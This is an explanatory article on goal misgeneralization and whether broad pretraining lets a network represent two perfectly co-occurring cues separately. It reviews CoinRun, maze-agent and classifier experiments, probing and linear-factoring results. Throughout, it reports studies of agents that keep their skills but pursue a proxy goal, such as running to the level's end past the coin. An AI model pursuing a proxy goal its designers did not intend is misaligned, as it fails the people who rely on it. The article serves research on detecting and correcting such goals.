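# Does broad pretraining keep apart two cues that fine-tuning always shows together?

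## What is the problem with two cues that always appear together?

A neural network can learn to rely on any property of its input that predicts the right output. Such a property is called a cue, and examples include an object's colour, shape and position on the screen. Two cues show perfect co-occurrence when their values match in every training example. Relying on either cue then gives the same results on the training data, so we can see which one the network uses only by testing it on a crossed input, where the two cues disagree.

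The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game used to test reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. Its character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. Only the coin gives reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to random reachable spots. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

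Raw scores make this behaviour look less odd than it is, because an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the coin 55.5% of the time in testing. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original experiment and added a control. Making the moved coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so "ignores" may be a little strong for some runs.

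The coin is the intended cue here, the one the designers want the agent to follow, and the end of the level is a proxy cue that matches it on every training level. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" therefore earn the same reward at the same moment, so the researchers could not have found out which goal the agent had learned by training it longer on those levels or studying its training scores more closely. "The end of the level" also covers more than one cue. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept running right in all 114 trials in which it got there, but the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall.

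Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. In a new environment, the agent keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The term doesn't cover an agent that gets stuck or moves aimlessly. Their formal definition requires that reward in the new environment be low and that the agent's path τ be more probable under a mixture of policies that each pursue some reward than under a mixture of policies that pursue none, written as p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). Shah and colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and also required that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Both definitions concern only behaviour and don't require the network to represent its goal, so they don't specify what happens inside an agent that runs past a coin.

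### What the training data leave open

A small linear model shows the ambiguity. Write a for the intended cue and b for the proxy cue, let each be +1 or −1, and suppose the model's output is

f = w_a·a + w_b·b.

If a = b in every training example, then f = (w_a + w_b)·a, and the data can fix only the sum of the weights. Suppose the right output is simply a. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the training data perfectly, but they give different answers on a crossed input, where the output is w_a − w_b (for a = +1, b = −1):

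| w_a | w_b | Output when a = b = +1 | Output when a = +1, b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| ½ | ½ | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | +1 | +5 |

Plain gradient descent, the standard way to train such a model, does not break the tie. While a = b, a small change to either weight alters the error by the same amount, so each training step moves both weights equally and leaves w_a − w_b where it started. That difference lies along the contrast direction, the direction in which the two cues differ from each other, and the training data do not vary along it at all. In this toy model the behaviour on crossed inputs therefore comes entirely from the starting weights. (A deep network also changes the features that feed into such weights, so the toy is only a guide.)

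One crossed example is enough to determine the weights. If the model must output +1 when a = +1 and b = −1, then w_a − w_b = 1, and the only solution left is w_a = 1, w_b = 0. Cues that almost always match are therefore an easier problem than cues that always match, and much of the best-known evidence concerns the easier problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, an agent whose training coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins everywhere. Rare crossed examples can still fail to help, because real training stops short of the best possible score. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if the share of crossed levels is no larger than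 the shortfall allowed in training, a policy that pursues only the proxy goal can pass as nearly optimal.

Shah and colleagues also give an example with no neural network. An assistant watches Alice choose flights twice and infers how she weighs cost, stops and night travel. Her true weights are (−1, −5, −3). The weights (1, −5, 2) explain both choices equally well, but an assistant that adopts them later books her the worst flight on offer, an expensive one at night. Two choices were too few to determine three weights, even though the cues did not match perfectly. As with cues that always match, the missing information has to come from somewhere else. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that separating features causally related to a label from those that merely correlate with it requires additional information.

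### Earlier training as a source of information

For many current systems, one obvious source is what the network learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers typically train frontier AI systems in several stages. The first stage, pretraining, is broad. A language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and an image model learns from millions of pictures, often with captions. Fine-tuning then trains the same network further on a narrower task. The CoinRun agent was trained from scratch, with random starting weights and only CoinRun levels to learn from. A foundation-model agent, by contrast, starts as a broadly pretrained network whose training data probably included coins in hands and fountains, and many corridors with no coin at the end.

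Earlier training can affect an agent's later goals. Brown and Young trained small maze agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them on a second kind. In each stage without distractor objects, the goal's colour and shape always appeared together. They then gave the agents choices between pairs of objects in 276 test environments. The agents' preference for features of the first goal persisted after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked those features. Both stages were narrow, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a broad first stage would do.

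Any such mark must be inside the network. A network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. The pattern of activations for an input is its representation. Researchers commonly use a probe to find out what a representation contains. They freeze the network, feed it many inputs, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each input from the activations alone. If a simple probe succeeds, researchers call the property decodable.

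### Reading a cue, factoring it, and acting on it

When people say that a network "separates" two cues, they may be talking about whether a probe can decode each cue, whether the two are linearly factored, or which one drives the network's behaviour. The answers to these questions can differ for the same network.

Decodability is the easiest to establish and the least informative. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained linear probes on untrained image networks. Probes on one layer identified an image's shape and its texture with more than 60% accuracy, where guessing would have given 4.3%. (The images combined shapes and textures freely, so the two cues did not always appear together.) Training from scratch on two matched cues can later suppress one of them. A more powerful probe does not solve this problem, because it may learn to compute the property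 itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes this risk in its review of the method.

Probes can also learn the wrong cue. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be detecting which word is present. If a probe is trained only on matched inputs, both cues fit the data equally well, as in the two-weight model, and crossed inputs are needed to separate them.

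Linear factoring is a claim about geometry. In the definition that Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, use, the representation of a combination is the sum of one vector per cue, so that

u(red, square) = u(red) + u(square).

Changing red to blue then shifts the activations by the same vector whatever the shape. A network can make both cues decodable without having this property. For example, a network could have a separate unit for each of four colour-shape combinations. A linear probe could detect red by adding the activations of the red-square and red-circle units, but changing red to blue would shift the activations by a different vector for squares than for circles.

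The reverse can happen too. Suppose a network represents the two cues from the earlier algebra as (a + b)·v, for a single vector v. The cues are linearly factored, because this is a sum of one vector per cue, but both crossed inputs map to the same point, so no probe could tell them apart. The argument about pretraining needs the stronger condition that the cues are separable, meaning that each can be read and changed in the activations independently of the other.

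Neither property is enough to establish what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a representation can hold leftover information that later computation never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by comparing language models whose training task required a linguistic property with others trained on control data that didn't require it. Probes found the property about equally well in both.

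*Understanding RL Vision* examined an agent trained from scratch on the game CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level, and found a direction in the agent's activations that responded to coins. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran the same agent on levels with the coin moved, and it went straight to the end unless it happened to run into the coin. When they repeated the analysis on the new levels, several features responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. The original direction may therefore have represented something closer to a coin in its usual place, but jbkjr and Langosco called the result inconclusive. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on the original analysis, commented that the agent's training levels and the new test levels came from slightly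 different versions of the game, which could account for some of the change.

### The argument from pretraining

The case for expecting something better from a pretrained network rests on four premises.

1. The pretraining data varied the two cues independently, showing each without the other.
2. The pretrained network therefore represents the two separately.
3. Fine-tuning on data in which the cues always match leaves that separation in place.
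4. Researchers can use the surviving separation to find out which goal the model has learned, or to correct it.

Pinchaud (2019) made an early version of the case in *Unsupervised pre-training helps to conserve views from input distribution*. The paper argues that when several features of the input each carry information about the label, pretraining without labels tends to conserve these "views", whereas networks trained only on the labels discard most of them.

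Each step in the chain can fail separately. A huge dataset may lack the variation that matters. Uselis and colleagues found that most of the noun-adjective pairs they checked in LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, never occurred. Some evidence suggests that variety in training helps produce distinct features. In *Understanding RL Vision*, two raters judged between 4% and 53% of an agent's features interpretable when it had trained on 100 CoinRun levels, and between 70% and 96% when it had trained on 100,000. However, the extra levels varied the layout but kept the coin at the end, and the article calls its hypothesis about diversity "highly unproven".

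It is harder to guess whether the separation survives fine-tuning. In the two-weight model, training on matched cues never changes the difference between the weights, so the separation might survive. But that model leaves out the changes that training makes to a real network's features.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes earlier work on a maze agent whose network contained "cheese channels", which researchers could switch off one at a time to redirect the agent. The agent had been trained from scratch on mazes where the cheese and the top right corner usually, but not always, went together. The work is encouraging because it shows that researchers can change an agent's goal by intervening in its network, but it leaves open whether the same would work after fine-tuning on cues that always appeared together.

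Even if all four premises hold, a network might represent both the coin and the end of the level well and still run for the end. The argument provides a way to detect and perhaps repair the wrong goal, but it does not imply that the model will choose the right one.

That would matter most where designers can't use the usual fix, which is to train on examples that separate the two cues. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method, an adversary searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In a maze, this means moving the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to follow it. They assume that designers can train on such levels once they find them, with a reliable reward, and accept that other assumptions may be necessary if no accessible level separates the two goals.

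Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical case of that kind. An assistant learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets her friends in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" lead to the same booking in every example. Nobody fine-tuning the assistant in 2018 could have given it records of Alice in a pandemic. But broad pretraining would have included accounts of people who stayed at home to avoid infection. If the four premises held for the pretrained model, its developers could look inside it for the difference between the two goals before the first lockdown.

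## What does a network trained from scratch learn about two such cues?

The baseline for judging pretraining is a network that starts from random weights and is trained only on examples where the two cues appear together. Hermann and Lampinen tested what such a network learns using Trifeature, a set of synthetic images. Each image shows one object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They rendered every combination 100 times at random positions and angles, for a total of 100,000 images. By selecting from these, they could control how often any two properties appeared together.

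In the most relevant experiment, each shape always appeared in its own colour, assigned at random. Every triangle might be red, for example, and every trapezoid orange. Two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, were trained to sort the images into seven classes, which they could do by shape, by colour or by both. In another version, each shape always had its own texture, and colour varied freely.

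Afterwards they trained linear probes to read shape, texture and colour from each network's upper layers. The three properties varied independently in the probes' training images, so a shape probe couldn't succeed by reading colour.

One cue was always much more decodable than the other. When shape matched colour, colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so. When shape matched texture, shape was the more decodable cue. Surprisingly, training sometimes made the weaker cue less decodable than it was in an untrained network, even though that cue always gave the right answer. In AlexNet, shape fell below its untrained level in two of the upper layers when it matched colour, and texture did so in one layer when it matched shape. ResNet-50 showed the same ranking and also lost some of its information about shape.

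Networks treat irrelevant cues in roughly the same way. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to name one property while the others varied independently, the irrelevant properties also became harder to decode, though decoding stayed above chance.

The results were different when the correlation was strong but imperfect. In a further experiment, one property defined the label and another matched it in between 10% and 90% of images (with ten possible values, 10% means no correlation). The second property was generally suppressed by a similar amount across this range, but at 90% it became slightly more decodable than in an untrained network. This experiment isn't exactly comparable to perfect co-occurrence, where the labels don't single out one of the two cues as the target, but it is a reason to be careful about treating a 90% match as nearly the same as a 100% match.

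### Why the easier cue wins

In Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, colour was the most decodable property, followed by shape and then texture. Training on matched pairs kept that order, so they could have predicted before training which property in each pair would be more decodable afterwards. A small change to the two-weight model from the previous section shows how random initial weights can determine what a network learns later.

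In that model the two cues entered at equal strength, so training moved both weights equally. Suppose instead that the network's starting features carry the proxy cue b three times as strongly as the intended cue a:

f = w_a·a + 3·w_b·b.

Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its cue, so w_b moves three times as far as w_a. Multiplying each weight by its cue triples the ratio again, so the proxy ends up contributing 0.9 of the output and the intended cue 0.1. On a crossed input with a = +1 and b = −1, the output is −0.8, which has the wrong sign.

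Depth makes the imbalance worse. As a minimal stand-in for a second layer, let each weight be the square of another number, w = u². Each weight now grows in proportion to its own current size as well as the strength of its cue:

dw_a/dt ∝ error · w_a, and dw_b/dt ∝ error · 3·w_b.

Growth therefore compounds until the error is gone. If both weights start at 0.001, the proxy finishes with about 0.993 of the output and the intended cue with about 0.007. A threefold advantage at the start has become a factor of more than 100. (Real networks are messier than this, and decodability is only a rough measure of a cue's strength.)

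*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a general mechanism by which learning one cue can prevent a network from learning another. When a network learns one cue faster, it soon classifies most examples correctly using that cue alone. Those examples then produce little gradient, leaving too little signal to learn the slower cue. The paper illustrates this with a network of 500 hidden units that classifies points on a plane. After a slight shift of the points makes the two classes separable along the horizontal axis, the network ignores the vertical axis, which it would otherwise have used as well. Longer training, other optimisers and several common regularisation methods did not change this.

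Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call the ease with which a network can extract a cue its availability. They varied availability separately from reliability by making one cue larger in the input. Nonlinear networks relied on the more available cue more than an optimal classifier would, even when it was somewhat less reliable than the other. In pictures of a circle and a square, drawing one object larger had this effect. Linear models showed little of this bias. This is compatible with the toy model above, because the cues in these experiments predicted the label at most 90% of the time and sometimes disagreed. The data could therefore determine the best weights for a linear model, which is impossible when the cues always match.

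Experiments on networks trained with cues that always occur together fit this account. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an experiment with one simple cue and 249 complex ones, each of which fully predicted the label. Scrambling the simple cue reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all 249 complex cues made no difference. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) compared three quite different architectures on matched cues and found that they relied on them in a consistent order. Colour was a strong cue in images of simple shapes, and in photographs of faces the networks tended to use ethnicity before gender or age. None of these three cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on the matched faces, so the networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled.

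When a network trained from scratch learns the harder of two cues, it does so because the cues sometimes disagree. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of binary digits with an easy cue that was right 65% of the time and a hard one that was right 90% of the time. A probe could already read the easy cue with about 75% accuracy before training, and the networks learned it first. Relying on it caused mistakes, which drove the networks to learn the hard cue and use the easy one less. When the easy cue was right 80% of the time, however, the networks relied on it more than on the hard one, and even nonlinear probes could recover little more of the hard cue than linear ones. If the two cues always appear together, the easy cue causes no mistakes that would drive a network to learn the hard one.

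The order in which a network learns cues affects how it represents them, even when it learns all of them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that had to report several features, so none was redundant. The features they learned earlier still tended to take up more of the representation. According to *Representation biases* (2025), pretraining a network on the hard feature narrowed this gap but did not fully remove it. This is pretraining on a very small scale, but it suggests that how easily a network learns a feature depends partly on its earlier training.

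### Do labels cause the problem?

A classifier may neglect a redundant cue because one cue is enough to produce the label. That reason doesn't apply to a network that must reconstruct the whole image. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models of this kind. Most were ordinary variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few numbers, called latents, and rebuild the image from them without labels. The methods the researchers tested encourage each latent to track a single factor, such as an object's size.

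In each dataset they correlated one pair of factors, for example the size of an object and the angle from which the image shows it. The correlation was strong but not perfect. They drew the two factors c₁ and c₂ from

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²),

where α puts the factors on the same scale and a smaller σ means a tighter correlation. They then measured how hard it was to assign the two factors to different latents, with higher scores meaning more entanglement. For size and angle the average score was 0.08 without correlation, 0.13 at σ = 0.7, 0.26 at σ = 0.4 and 0.38 at σ = 0.2. The effect was much smaller in two other datasets, where the strongest correlation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

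In strongly correlated data, one of the entangled latents typically followed size and angle as they rose together, and another followed the small differences between them. The second latent lies along the contrast direction. As σ shrinks to zero, the data stop varying in that direction, so encoding it no longer improves reconstruction.

Träuble and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder of this type can match the true distribution only if its latents entangle the factors. In such a model, the latents are assumed to vary independently. If one latent encoded size and another encoded angle, the model would assign probability to every combination of the two, including combinations that never appear in the data, and would fit the data less well. The proof depends on the assumption of independent latents, so it doesn't carry over directly to a classifier or an agent.

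Two factors that are entangled in this sense can still be recoverable. If one number stores their sum and another stores their difference, for example, a linear probe can recover both. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression from the two entangled latents to the two factors. This reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the next strongest. Linear regression worked less well for factors with no natural order, such as colour, where a nonlinear function could help. One model also reconstructed images with combinations of size and angle that had effectively zero probability in training, and placed them sensibly among its existing latents.

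Another remedy was to train on pairs of images that differ in only one factor, without telling the model which. This often separated the factors perfectly, however strongly they were correlated. But both remedies need some images in which the two cues don't match. If the cues always match, no two training images can differ in one cue but not the other.

Labels for both cues don't guarantee separation either. In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) studied a linear problem in which a model sees noisy measurements of two quantities whose correlation is 0.8 and must estimate each quantity. The best estimate of each puts a weight of 0.81 on its own measurement and 0.14 on the other, because the other measurement helps cancel noise. This explains 91.9% of the variance in training but only 87.6% once the correlation is gone. If we set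 the correlation to 1 in the same formula, all the weights become equal, at just under ½, so the two estimates are identical for every input, including crossed ones.

Funke and colleagues fixed the problem by requiring the two parts of the representation to be independent once the value of a cue is known. The model then explained 90.9% of the variance both with and without the correlation. That requirement can help only if one cue still varies when the other is held fixed, so this result also doesn't show what happens when the cues match perfectly.

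### Agents that look for a coloured shape

Agents complicate this question because researchers usually observe which object an agent goes to, not how well it represents each cue. Brown and Young made many such observations of maze agents trained on cues that matched perfectly. Each goal object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. They trained 12 agents, one for each combination, and then trained a copy of each agent on each of eight second goals, for 108 agents in all.

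The 276 test environments covered every possible pair from a list of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Nothing in training had settled whether an agent that looks for red crosses should prefer a red ring or a blue cross, so its choices might have been erratic. They weren't. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using three quarters of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. (They left out near-ties, and the average covers a larger group of 298 agents, some of which had trained with distractor objects.)

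Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, but the balance depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any colour or shape.

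This reverses the ranking in Trifeature, where colour beat shape. Brown and Young relate their result to known biases of convolutional networks, the type of image network they used, but Hermann and Lampinen's networks were convolutional too. Without probes on the untrained maze agents, we can't tell whether shape was more decodable in them from the start or whether the rule fails for agents. Either way, we can't assume that colour or shape will win in a new task.

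The two-stage agents kept their preferences from the first stage, and these affected what they learned in the second. When an agent trained on red diamonds was then trained on red crosses, its preference for red grew stronger, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. It could already reach the new goal by following red, so it had little need to learn about the shape.

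Brown and Young's mathematical model of this process has the same structure as gradient starvation. The value v of an object is a sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training on a goal changes the underlying variables w by an amount proportional to

(1 − τv) · Sᵀφ.

Here φ lists the goal's features, S is a matrix that controls how quickly each feature gains value, and τ is a constant. Learning stops as v approaches 1/τ. A shared feature such as red gives the second goal a high value from the start, which leaves less for the new shape to gain. With one set of 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases in the data used to fit it. A version that ignored everything before the final stage did so in 77.3%.

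This complicates the argument from pretraining. If a network already responds strongly to one of two matched cues, fine-tuning may reinforce that response and teach it little about the other.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other random choices. The choice of seed could matter a good deal, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They re-examined an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which agents were trained to reach a yellow line, so colour and shape matched perfectly. The agents later chose a yellow gem over a red line, apparently because colour influenced them more than shape. The graphics may partly explain this choice, since shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about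 a fifth of the time.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many of the same agents chose the line, as if they were now selecting by shape.

They suggest this happens because the agent receives colour as three separate grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those channels, and an agent can learn to find it through either one. An agent that relies on the red channel can easily spot a yellow gem but may miss a green line, while one that relies on the green channel can see both. To test this, they trained 100 new agents on a plain black background, where a green line is absent from the red channel. The agents split about evenly between preferring red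 lines and preferring green lines, and this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose a yellow gem over a red line. Much of the apparent preference for shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of channel, although shape or something else could account for the remaining 44%.

The agents had divided up the input differently from the people who designed the test, so asking whether they followed colour or shape was partly the wrong question. Their choices also varied when only the random seed changed. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

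### What remains of the weaker cue

Training from scratch doesn't necessarily merge two matched cues completely. Many of the suppressed cues in Hermann and Lampinen's networks stayed partly decodable, and a weak trace may be enough for a probe or a later correction. Some cues are also already separate in the input, so the network only has to preserve the separation rather than learn it. Red and green arrive in different channels, and the coin and the end wall in CoinRun occupy different pixels. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet.

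Features that often occur together can even end up further apart in a network's representation. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examined small networks that had to represent more features than they had dimensions. When two features often appeared together, the networks placed them at right angles, which keeps one from interfering with the other. But the networks' task required them to tell the features apart, and the paper describes the pairs as frequently active together, which is weaker than always.

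The best evidence that networks learn the two cues separately comes from *Complexity Matters*, in which Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. One group of entries in each string encoded the intended cue, and another encoded a simpler proxy. The intended cue always gave the right label, and the proxy matched the label 90% of the time. The networks developed two largely distinct groups of neurons. One learned the proxy early and kept it, while the other gradually came to respond to the intended cue.

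They found something similar in image networks by retraining the last layer to predict each cue and then counting the neurons with large weights. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures in which the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time. There, 135 neurons mattered for the bird, 72 for the background and only 6 for both. In Domino, which joins two unrelated pictures into one image, the counts were 86, 81 and 5, again with a 95% match. The counts depend on the threshold for a large weight, but the overlap is small.

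None of these matches was perfect, and Qiu and colleagues supply a formula that shows why this matters. Suppose the cues agree in a share λ of the examples and the network has learned to use the proxy as well as it can. It then gives probability λ to the label that the proxy suggests. Its remaining error is 1 − λ on examples where the cues agree, which make up a share λ of the data, and λ on examples where they disagree, which make up a share 1 − λ. Both groups therefore contribute λ(1 − λ) to the gradient for the intended cue. Compared with uncorrelated cues (λ = ½), that gradient shrinks by a factor of 4λ(1 − λ):

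| Examples in which the cues agree | Gradient for the intended cue, relative to uncorrelated cues |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 |

A small gradient can be enough if training lasts long enough. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the intended cue perfectly even at 99%. At 100%, the formula gives a gradient of zero. But the formula describes a network that has finished learning the proxy. Before that point, the network can still learn the intended cue to some extent, which may be one reason losing cues don't always vanish.

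Pretraining probably also contributes to the Waterbirds result. Qiu and colleagues note that networks trained from random weights fail to learn the bird cue on that dataset, whereas in pretrained networks the intended cue can often be decoded accurately from the start.

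## Does broad pretraining give each cue its own representation?

Broad pretraining data probably includes most everyday cues in many combinations. To judge whether this leads a network to represent each cue separately, we need to know how many combinations are enough. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that controlled that number.

Uselis and colleagues took two cues, such as colour and shape, with n possible values each, giving an n × n grid of combinations. They trained networks on some combinations, chosen so that each value appeared in exactly k of them, and tested the networks on the rest. When k = 1, each colour is paired with a different shape, so the cues co-occur perfectly. As k rises towards n, the cues vary more independently. Other properties, such as position, varied freely throughout.

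The main networks started from random weights and learned to name both cues at once, with a separate output for each. To favour the networks, the researchers even used the test images to pick the best version of each one. When each cue had three values and each value appeared in two combinations during training, the networks were almost perfect on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. On coloured handwritten digits, for example, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one cue fell by only 3% to 17%, as we might expect if the networks mostly learned the easier cue.

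Uselis and colleagues found that more images of the same combinations hardly helped. At k = 1, with up to four times as many images, accuracy on new combinations stayed 60–80% below accuracy on familiar ones. This is unsurprising, because if red always goes with square, "red" and "square" are two names for the same class, and both outputs receive the same training signal. If the outputs end up giving matching answers, at most one can be right on a red circle, so their average accuracy on new combinations can't exceed 50%, however many images the network sees.

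New combinations did improve accuracy, both when the researchers raised k and when they added more colours and shapes while leaving out just one combination for each value.

### From decodable to linearly factored

Uselis and colleagues also looked inside the networks. They trained probes on images of every combination to see whether each cue was decodable. To measure linear factoring, they estimated one vector u for each value of each cue and calculated how much of the variation in the activations the sums of these vectors explained:

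R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − (u_colour + u_shape)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − f̄‖².

Here f(x) is the network's representation of image x, f̄ is the average representation, and the sums run over all the images. An R² of 1 means the representation is perfectly factored. A third measure was the average cosine similarity between one cue's vectors and the other's, which is zero when the two sets are at right angles on average.

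As the share of combinations in training rose, the networks went through three phases:

| Share of combinations seen | Probe accuracy | Linear factoring | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Little | About chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | Starting to emerge | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% | R² above 0.8, cosine similarity below 0.1 | Above 90% on most datasets |

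Uselis and colleagues call the features in the lowest range spurious because they don't reliably identify either cue. The boundaries are approximate. In one summary, Uselis and colleagues start the middle phase at 10% and put the final cosine similarity below 0.2.

The middle phase matters most for the argument from pretraining. In this phase, a network contains enough information to identify both cues, but a classifier trained on a few combinations may still fail on the others. Pretraining that covers half the combinations of two cues might therefore make both decodable without making them linearly factored.

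The percentages don't carry over to cues with only two values, such as "coin present" and "coin absent". With ten values per cue, k = 1 covers 10% of the grid, but with two it covers 50%, even though the cues still match in every example. Counting how many values of the other cue each value has appeared with is therefore safer than measuring the percentage of the grid covered.

### Why two combinations can be enough

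A new task needs far fewer training combinations if the representation is already linearly factored. Uselis and colleagues proved that two combinations for each cue value are then enough to train a linear classifier to identify both cues correctly in every unseen combination.

In the small example below, each number is one coordinate of a network's activations, averaged over images of one combination, with the overall average subtracted. The training data contain six of the nine combinations, and question marks stand for the other three.

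| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 1 | ? |
| Green | ? | −2 | 2 |
| Blue | −3 | ? | −4 |

A red circle gives 1 and a green circle gives −2, so changing green to red adds 3 for circles. In a factored representation, this change adds 3 whatever the shape. A green triangle gives 2, so a red triangle must give 5. A red square gives 6, so a green square must give 6 − 3 = 3. A blue square gives 9 less than a red square, so a blue circle must give 1 − 9 = −8.

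We can also work out what each cue contributes. Red is 3 above green and 9 above blue, and the three colour contributions must sum to zero because we measured from the average. Red therefore contributes 4, green 1 and blue −5. Subtracting these from the table gives 2 for square, −3 for circle and 1 for triangle. (The six known cells provide only five independent equations, since any one of them follows from the other five. The requirement that each cue's contributions sum to zero settles the rest.)

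Now suppose that the data contain only red squares, green circles and blue triangles, with values 6, −2 and −4. If colour contributes all of each value and shape nothing, a red triangle gives 6. If shape contributes everything, it gives −4. The correct answer is still 5, but we can't work that out from the matched data. Even if a pretrained network has a perfectly factored representation, images in which the cues always match would not reveal which part of it is colour and which is shape. That information has to come from crossed inputs or another source, such as the names of the cues in a model that also processes text.

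The proof has two conditions that real data may not meet. First, the vectors for the two cues must together span 2n − 1 dimensions, so that no mixture of colour differences can equal a shape difference. This condition rules out the earlier example of a network that stores only (a + b)·v, and it becomes hard to meet as the number of values grows. Second, the combinations must form a chain that links every value to every other. Without such a chain, two combinations per value aren't enough. For example, if red and green appear only as squares and circles, while blue and yellow appear only as triangles and stars, no shape lets us compare red with blue.

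In a follow-up paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked the reverse question, whether a model that copes with new combinations must have a factored representation. They considered a fixed network and linear classifiers trained on its activations by gradient descent. The classifiers had to name each cue correctly in every combination and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. They proved that, for cues with two values each, the classifiers can do this only if the representation is linearly factored and the directions for different cues are at right angles.

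The theorem requires training data with three of the four combinations of two such cues, but cues that always appear together provide only two. It therefore gives a reason to expect factored representations in pretrained models that handle new combinations well, but it doesn't cover a classifier trained only on matched cues.

### How well pretrained image models separate cues

Uselis and colleagues applied the same tests to models that other groups had trained on large image collections. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and the DINO models learn from images without labels. They froze each model and estimated a vector for each value of each attribute, such as a particular colour or shape, from two combinations per value. They then used these vectors to classify images of the remaining combinations. A perfectly factored representation would have scored 100%.

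None of the models achieved this on every cue, but they came close on some. The best model exceeded 90% on at least one cue in every dataset, and all the models exceeded 90% at identifying the background in computer-generated scenes with animals. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 was better at shape, size and orientation. In photographs of real objects, all the models identified colour almost perfectly but shape less reliably. So even within one pretrained model, the argument from pretraining may hold for some pairs of cues but not others.

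The training objectives may explain some of these differences. Captions often mention colour, so representing it helps CLIP match images to captions. DINO is trained to produce similar outputs for versions of an image with randomly altered colours, so precise colour information is less useful for its task. Uselis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

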